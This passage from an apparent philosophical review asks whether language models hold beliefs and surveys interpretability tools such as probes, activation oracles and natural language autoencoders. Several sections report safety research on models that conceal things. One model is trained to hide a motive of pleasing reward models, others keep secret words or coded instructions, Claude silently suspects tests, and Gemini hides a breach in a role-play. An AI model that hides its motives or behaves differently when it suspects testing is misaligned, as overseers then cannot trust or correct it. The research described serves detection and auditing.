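The researchers estimated α and β from most of the cases. In the remaining cases, they estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone improved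 predictions over chance by more than 90% as much as all the other answers combined.

### Predicting an unfamiliar kind of decision

In this test, the method had examples of every prompt. An observer who has seen a model answer hundreds of similar bets can estimate where its answers change from no to yes without understanding what a bet is. Smolin and Wilder therefore also tried to predict kinds of decision that the method had not seen. For this they used one α and one β for all the framings:

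logit P(yes) = α + β × [logit(*z*) − logit(*t*)]

Here *t* is the threshold that the prompt implies, such as 20% for the bet that gains 4 points. The researchers fitted the formula to two framings and predicted the third, did the same with the domains, and also left out a framing and a domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions almost always ranked a yes above a no, and explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were significantly worse than when the formula had been fitted to examples of every framing and domain.

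The method learns α and β from examples but takes *t* from decision theory. The researchers supplied the rule that a bet at 4 to 1 corresponds to a threshold of 20%, because examples of thresholds and costs are not enough to infer it. The experiment shows how much a small piece of theory can add to examples, but not that predicting unfamiliar decisions requires a prior theory. Another learner might have inferred the rule from a wider range of choices, as the network ToMnet learned facts about agents' limited sight. The rule describes how a degree of belief should combine with what is at stake, and leaves open what a belief is or what gives it content.

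The prompts also state what is at stake, so the observer does not have to infer what the model wants. Clara's bets on rain were hard to interpret because money might have been worth more to her on wet days. Smolin and Wilder avoid most of that difficulty by testing beliefs under goals they specify. Some of it remains with the weaker models, which often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another framing. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be caution about risk rather than a mistake. They suggest that weaker models may still have degrees of belief, but ones that do not work like probabilities.

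### Is successful prediction enough?

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, by contrast, hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. They call their view *objective interpretationism* because they think such beliefs are fully real. On this view, beliefs exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them, just as geologists accept that tectonic plates exist because the best theory of the earth includes them.

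The standard of predicting behavior "well enough" has to allow for some irrationality. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that any system that works by predicting the next word will have incoherent probabilities when asked about the world. A bookmaker could therefore offer it a set of bets that it would accept and that would lose it money whatever happened. He also argues that its preferences will be circular, so that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. But people's probabilities and preferences are not perfectly coherent either, so this is no reason to deny models beliefs altogether.

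A stronger objection comes from philosophers who think that beliefs require a certain inner structure. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) gives the example of Jerry Fodor, for whom having a belief means standing in a relation to an inner representation whose parts the thinker can recombine in other thoughts. A system could lack such representations and still be easy to predict. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss an extreme case based on an example of Ned Block's, a table that stores a model's response to each of a huge number of inputs. If Smolin and Wilder tested the table on those inputs, *z* would predict its answers as well as it predicts the model's. An interpretationist must either say that the table has beliefs or add a condition about how a believer produces its answers. The second option seems better,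 but it means that prediction alone is not enough for belief.

Some sceptics say that a system must share features of human psychology to have beliefs, such as feeling bad when evidence contradicts them. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* answers with a comparison to sight. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different kinds of cell. A biologist can treat one kind as essential when studying vertebrate sight, but not when studying sight in general. Similarly, human beliefs and a model's states might belong to some broader category. This suggestion is reasonable, but someone still has to show that the broader category explains more than the two narrower ones do.

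Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a much bolder position, that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, for example that it understands a question about the capital of France, and reason from these to the rest of its mental life. They reject the argument that a model has no beliefs because it is "just" predicting text, since a Van Gogh painting is pigment in oil and still a great work of art. They also deny that a model's bizarre mistakes show it has no mind, since children make bizarre mistakes too. Both replies are good, but they only remove objections. The positive case depends on the observations, and a sceptic will say that "it understood the question" already assumes what is in dispute. Cappelen and Dever spend a chapter defending this starting point.

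In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini make a narrower case for *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with files of observations, goals and plans. In Smallville, a simulated town from 2023, one agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident and asked them what activities they would like. Little besides the goal connects these conversations. But the programmers designed the agents to consult their goals and memories when making plans, so it is not very surprising that everyday psychology predicts what they do. An ordinary chatbot has no file of goals for an observer to read.

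### Role-play

When a chatbot seems to believe something, it may only be playing a character who does. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers questions about it, and finally names a teapot, for example. If the user regenerates that last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well. In that case it had never settled on an object, just as a model that writes clues about "Marion Starlight" may not have settled on Robespierre. Shanahan and colleagues mainly had in mind models that were only pre-trained. They add that a chatbot could settle on an object by recording it in hidden text, as models that reason privately before answering can now do.

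Role-play is a good explanation for some of the strange claims language models make. When Anthropic let a copy of its model Claude run a small vending business, the model announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* notes that the model could not do this, so attributing the intention to it would not help predict what it did.

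The comparison with acting has a weakness. An actor can play an angry king convincingly because she knows how angry people behave and wants to seem angry. If a model has no beliefs or desires, it is unclear why attributing them to its characters predicts so well what the characters do. A defender of the role-play view can answer that human writing is full of people acting on their beliefs, and that a model has learned to continue such patterns. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* finds this answer more convincing for early models than for assistants that keep a steady character, search the web, use what they find and cooperate with other agents. It suggests that these assistants may be "minimal cognitive agents", with states that resemble human beliefs in some respects and to some degree.

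Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between acting for oneself and playing a character who does so begins to look "a little moot" once the role-play affects the world. For example, an agent might play a travel assistant who believes that a train is cancelled, and so book Ruth on a different one. She will be on that train whether the agent holds the belief or only plays someone who does.

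Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, asks when the word "belief" is appropriate for language models, and explains that he never meant to claim they cannot have beliefs. People learned to use the word for creatures that can, for example, walk over to a pot, see whether it is full of water, and change what they say and do as a result. A chatbot that only exchanges text cannot do this. He thinks the word needs fewer qualifications as systems gain cameras, tools and bodies. This is a sensible way to treat a question of degree, but an observer cannot use it to determine which beliefs a particular system has.

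### Prompts that change the belief

To test whether a detector can catch an AI system lying, researchers need examples of lies, and to recognise a lie they have to know what the system believes. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this surprisingly hard. In one experiment, they told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then seemed to be lying when it said it was Qwen, but it kept to this claim under ordinary questioning and gave it up only when the researchers presented strong evidence or used prompts like those people use to get round a model's safeguards. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers conclude that the original instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself.

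Another prompt cast the model as a secret agent who has reason to hide a possible security breach from the President. Gemini assured the President that all was well, but it wrote the scene like a story, describing the agent's posture and gaze. When the researchers told models they could stop role-playing after prompts of this kind, the models almost always went back to their own identity. Gemini was probably not trying to deceive anyone.

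A prompt can change a model's belief, start a role-play or give the model a reason to lie, and the model may write the same false sentence in all three cases. People also play roles and change their minds, but an experimenter can usually assume that their beliefs about who they are won't change.

Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps an observer work out the third. Someone watching an animal can usually assume that it wants food, safety or a mate, and can infer what it believes from how it moves. Researchers are much less sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything. In ordinary conversation, a model's only actions are the things it writes, so researchers cannot compare what it says with what it does. They have more evidence when the model is an agent that books trains or edits software.

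### Network, conversation or persona?

One network can carry on thousands of conversations at once. If one of them includes the news that the 9.15 to Lyon is cancelled, the network may still recommend that train in another. So it is unclear whether the believer is the network, the single conversation, or a persona that can appear in many conversations.

Smolin and Wilder tested part of this question by having two models write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each domain, and then give five probabilities after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which passage came before them. *z* usually predicted an answer better when it was estimated from other answers that followed the same passage. But answers that followed a different passage still helped somewhat, so conversations with the same network tend to have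 similar beliefs.

Goldstein argues that each conversation is a separate agent, and that it is a mistake to look for one set of beliefs for the whole network. On this view, Gemini can believe that it is Qwen in one conversation and that it is Gemini in another without contradicting itself. The view applies less naturally to what all the conversations share, such as knowledge of kidney disease from training. An observer can reasonably attribute that knowledge to the network and the news about the train to the conversation, which is consistent with Smolin and Wilder's results.

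### Why inner states need behavioural evidence

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a network's activations, but Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that recognising a belief there requires studying behaviour. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. A host may doubt that a guest is really allergic to nuts but still cook as if she were, because a mistake could kill her. He would still place a small bet against the allergy. Beliefs change with the evidence, whereas acceptance also changes with what is at stake. An inner state that guides the cooking could be either, so an observer has to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see what changes.

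Smolin and Wilder did half of this by varying the stakes while keeping the evidence the same. A single value of *z* fitted the strongest models' answers at every level of stakes, which is some evidence that those answers reflect beliefs and not mere acceptance. But in every prompt, the model made a single decision about a written case. Friedman and Duede want researchers to vary much more, including the history of the conversation, the user's purpose and the tools the model can use.

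They support their argument with research on fish that sense their surroundings using weak electric fields. Scientists had studied how the fish responded to electrical signals that covered the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals mostly came from other fish communicating, while signals from prey covered a much smaller area. They then tested signals like those from prey and discovered a filtering mechanism in the fish that their earlier experiments had missed.

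## Can content be read from a model's internal states by training on examples?

Chalmers proposes a running log of a system's attitudes, but the log could not be complete. A system that believes it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Paris is in Peru, and so on without end. He therefore suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones. He expects the project to take decades.

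Researchers can already produce something like a log of *concepts*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct activations from a code with a huge number of units, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic trained one with 34 million units on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a unit that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. But such a log would contain "kill" and "humans" for both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans", so it would fall well short of a log of attitudes.

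### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one thing. The classifiers that read the board from Othello-GPT's activations were probes. To train one for the square e4, researchers label each recorded activation with what is on e4, which they work out from the moves, and then test the probe on games that weren't used in training. A probe may detect information that the network never uses, so it mattered that altering the activations also changed Othello-GPT's moves.

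Labelling is harder outside board games, because someone has to know the truth about each example. Even in Othello, the labels describe the board rather than what the network represents. If the network represents a white disc on e4 when the disc is black, the label "black" misdescribes the network's state, and training pushes the probe to ignore the error. This hardly matters for a network that is nearly always right, but it is a serious problem for anyone trying to detect a system's mistakes.

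Goals are harder to label than facts because there is no reference listing what a system wants. Chalmers sees no obvious way to train a probe for goals without independent information about them. Researchers could instruct a model to pursue a goal and label its activations with that goal, but the probe might then detect the instruction instead.

Each probe also covers only one proposition, so probes cannot reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for. Feng and colleagues eased this restriction in 2024 for very simple texts. They trained one probe for names, another for countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Together, the three probes can produce propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy."

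### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, replaced the separate probes with a single language model that answers questions about activations in ordinary words. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study, with some additional training. Its prompt contains a few placeholder symbols followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" When the oracle reaches a placeholder, a program adds a recorded activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*:

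new *h* = *h* + |*h*| × *v* ÷ |*v*|

Here |*h*| is the length of *h* when *h* is treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so the recorded activation contributes only its direction.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about instructions the original model received, for example to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is favourable. In the third kind, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that came just before or after the recorded activations. The right answers all come from the text, so nobody has to know beforehand what the activations represent.

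Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether the oracle could report information that was not in the text. They used 20 versions of Google's model Gemma, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Given only activations and a question about the secret word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, models followed coded instructions that they had learned not to reveal. The oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. Training on examples about texts had apparently taught the oracle to report some information that the texts did not contain.

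### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle answers only the questions that people think to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, wanted descriptions that nobody had to prompt with a particular question. They used two copies of the model under study. One, the activation verbalizer, describes an activation in English, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training has four steps:

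1. Researchers cut passages of text at random points and record the model's activation at the last token, in one layer.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each passage, but not the activation, and writes down the four or five features that a model must be "thinking about" as it predicts what comes next.
3. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
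4. The verbalizer then describes new activations without any summaries to copy. Training rewards it for descriptions from which the reconstructor comes close to the original activation, and also adjusts the reconstructor to do better with whatever the verbalizer writes.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

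A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The score was usually 0.3 to 0.4 after the third step and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of the fourth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that descriptions can score well without being readable or related to what the activation represents. In early runs without the third step, some descriptions became garbled while the score went up. A penalty for departing too far from the style learned in the third step also helps keep the descriptions readable.

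The descriptions have helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In these conversations, the descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model used it, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

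Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether the method can uncover a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. According to the study, reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, share 52 odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to cater to 47 of them and to conceal this. An AI auditor then had to discover the motive behind the model's strange habits. Auditors with an autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without an autoencoder, even when they had other tools for looking inside the model.

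This is a real improvement, though most audits still failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it had also learned about the invented study. Its successful descriptions might therefore have come partly from its own memory. The choice of layer also mattered, since autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the motive behind them.

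### Are the descriptions true?

Many of the details in descriptions of activations are invented. One description, of an activation from a rhyme about a rabbit, quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors remained about equally common throughout training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned a text's general theme rather than its details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

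*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results from repeating the training on three open models. False or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, eventually making up 78% to 84% of all claims. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave several other names. Even so, a separate language model that read only the descriptions could pick out a text's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can evidently carry a lot of information about a text even if most of its claims are false or unsupported.

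*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests whether descriptions help a reader tell true from false. An AI judge had to choose between a true account of a conversation and versions with one or two claims changed. Given the descriptions, it closed 12% of the gap between an uninformed score and a perfect one for one model, and about 25% for another. Given the conversation itself, it closed 92% to 100%. Readers of the descriptions were much better at identifying which conversation an account was about. Training rewards roughly that skill, because the reconstructor has to find the right activation but never has to reject a false claim about it.

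A true description may also come from the text alone. Anyone who reads a question about rabbits can report that the user is asking about rabbits, without looking inside a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model with the full text would probably do well on most of their tests. Tests with secret words give better evidence. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers to models that had learned to hint at a secret word after the verbalizers' training was over. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizers might have guessed some of these from the hints, but they could not have learned in training which word the model was hiding.

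Activation oracles have similar problems. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that their answers are often too vague to check and that they give made-up details when pressed. It describes three tasks in which paraphrasing the nearby text could not help. The oracle had to predict the answer to a sum before the model wrote it, recognise reasoning that secretly aimed to please the user, and identify what was missing from a logic puzzle. The oracle did no better than chance, or barely better, on all three. In the first task, it gave the same few numbers whatever the sum was.

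Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reply that part of this failure comes from how researchers score the answers. On a task about pleasing the user, the original oracle nearly always answered "no" and so was right only half the time. But when a case where "yes" was correct was paired at random with one where "no" was correct, the oracle gave "yes" a higher probability in the first case 83% of the time. Its probabilities therefore contained some information about the user that its answers did not show.

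A researcher who cannot check an oracle's answer needs another way to judge how far to trust it. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared ways to do this, using models with secret words. Asking the oracle how confident it was did not help. In one pair of examples, it reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question twenty times worked better, because the right answer came up in 75% of the samples and the wrong one in only 10%. If the researcher could list the possible words beforehand, comparing the probabilities the oracle gave them worked better still. Bauer and colleagues kept only answers that at least eight out of ten samples agreed on. Of these, 94% were correct, but they covered only 19% of the cases.

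Training can also teach a reader not to report some content. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were each hiding a word, expecting the oracles to become specialists in that word. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle named the hidden word 94% of the time, oracles trained on models with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time. Simple probes could still detect the word inside this last group, so the information had reached these oracles, but they had learned not to report it.

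### An autoencoder that starts from falsehoods

An experiment that Denamganaï cites shows how much depends on Claude's summaries in the second step of training. The experimenters trained several autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and varied only Claude's summaries. In the mildest version, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but it disappeared in the first eighth of the reconstruction training. It took up space in descriptions that had a length limit, and because it was always the same, it didn't help to reconstruct any particular activation. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into all its summaries, and training removed nearly all of that too.

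In the main version, they asked Claude to identify the important features of each passage and replace them with related falsehoods. For a passage about Latin American textile art, Claude's summary falsely placed the craft's origins in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After the verbalizers were trained, Claude judged their claims about 1,000 new passages. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the passage, and partly correct claims received partial credit.

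| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, after learning from the summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained, after reconstruction training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims, after learning from the summaries | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims, after reconstruction training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from falsehoods ended up rebuilding activations almost as well as the ordinary one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reconstruction training made its claims very slightly more accurate and the ordinary autoencoder's claims less accurate.

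There are two likely explanations, and both may be correct. The first is that some of what Claude wrote was true. It usually quoted the last word of a passage correctly even when everything else was false, and the last word matters a lot for reconstruction. Another autoencoder, whose starting summaries contained only the paragraph about the last word, reached 0.67. The second explanation is that the falsehoods followed a pattern. If passages about Latin American crafts regularly led to claims about Portuguese fishing villages, the reconstructor could learn that those claims stood for Latin American crafts.

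### What selected the content

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule out the second possibility. Suppose a verbalizer writes "reward" wherever it would have written "penalty", and the other way round, and the reconstructor swaps the words back before it starts. If *V* is the original verbalizer, *R* the original reconstructor, *s* the swap and *a* an activation, then:

*R*(*s*⁻¹(*s*(*V*(*a*)))) = *R*(*V*(*a*))

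The two pairs rebuild every activation equally well, but a person who reads the new descriptions in the ordinary way will be wrong about rewards and penalties. This is worse than the usual problem with finite examples, because even unlimited activations would not distinguish the two pairs.

The experiment only approximates such a swap, since the scores differed slightly and some true claims survived. But it suggests that the starting examples largely determined the content of the descriptions, and that fitting the activations did not. The two autoencoders described the same model and had the same reward, and differed only in Claude's summaries. Reconstruction training did have some influence, as the Carthage versions show. It removed what stayed the same from one activation to the next, but it did not directly favor true claims over false ones that varied with the activations.

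One should be careful in drawing conclusions from this, because Qwen2.5-7B is small, the experimenters used a fifth of the usual training data, and the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 makes true claims much more often. A claim that is false of the text could also be true of the activation if the model has misunderstood the text, though it is hard to believe that this explains 99.3% of the claims. The experiment shows that this way of training a reader does not by itself find definite content in activations, but it does not show that they have none.

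Claude's ordinary summaries also reflect a view of what models think. The instructions told Claude that a model's thoughts are the features it uses to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned from the resulting summaries without being given that assumption, much as the child picks up her parents' view of whether dogs have beliefs. Most of the summaries were about grammar, genre and topic, so they gave the verbalizer little practice in distinguishing beliefs from goals or suppositions, which a thought log would require.

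### Can better training or further tests fix the content?

Lek and colleagues try to improve the usual reward, which they point out depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but it gets no reward because east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a blurred copy of the activation and has to remove the blur. If the blurred copy looks equally like north and east, "east or west" rules out north, and the description gets a reward.

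Flow-NLA's descriptions were still useful, and false claims decreased during training. But Lek and colleagues accept that Flow-NLA may still reward unsupported wording. Denamganaï's argument seems to apply here too, because a reconstructor that removes blur could also learn to undo a swap of "reward" and "penalty".

Another approach is to test descriptions on cases where the truth is known. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does this with stories made by filling in a fixed template, so researchers can work out exactly what each activation could contain. As with probes, this works only for content someone knows beforehand.

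Interventions can reveal more because they connect the words to what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt that offered a reward for even numbers and then asked it for an odd one, but it nearly always gave an even number. They took the verbalizer's description of an activation from the prompt and changed the reward to a penalty. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. If "reward" and "penalty" had traded meanings, the original description would have mentioned a penalty, and changing it to a reward would have led to more odd numbers. Researchers can therefore use the intervention to detect a swap that they couldn't detect from the reconstruction score.

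The experiment was fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour and the effect did not appear in the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, also doubt that the experiment reveals a belief. They accept that the state influences the choice of number. But the state could be a belief that even numbers earn a reward, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency to produce certain outputs, and the intervention would have the same effect in each case.

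Šekrst and Geld make a similar objection to Anthropic's finding that Claude often suspects a test without mentioning it. The descriptions suggested this suspicion on 26% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. They tended to suggest it less often when test prompts were rewritten to look more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that merely tracked how artificial a prompt looked would change in the same way.

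More varied tests of behaviour could help to separate these possibilities. Denamganaï ran a model with and without a hint in the prompt to find out whether the hint had caused its answer. This comparison revealed the hint's influence, and a probe could detect it in the activations, but the autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned it.

Researchers could test the supposed belief about even numbers in a similar way. If the model believes that even numbers earn a reward, a later message that the rule has changed should change the state. The belief should also affect other decisions, such as what the model advises another system to answer. And it should lead the model to favour even numbers only if the model wants the reward. A tendency to write even numbers would not have these effects. To design such a test, researchers need principles about how beliefs respond to evidence and combine with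 desires, which neither the reconstruction score nor Claude's summaries provide.
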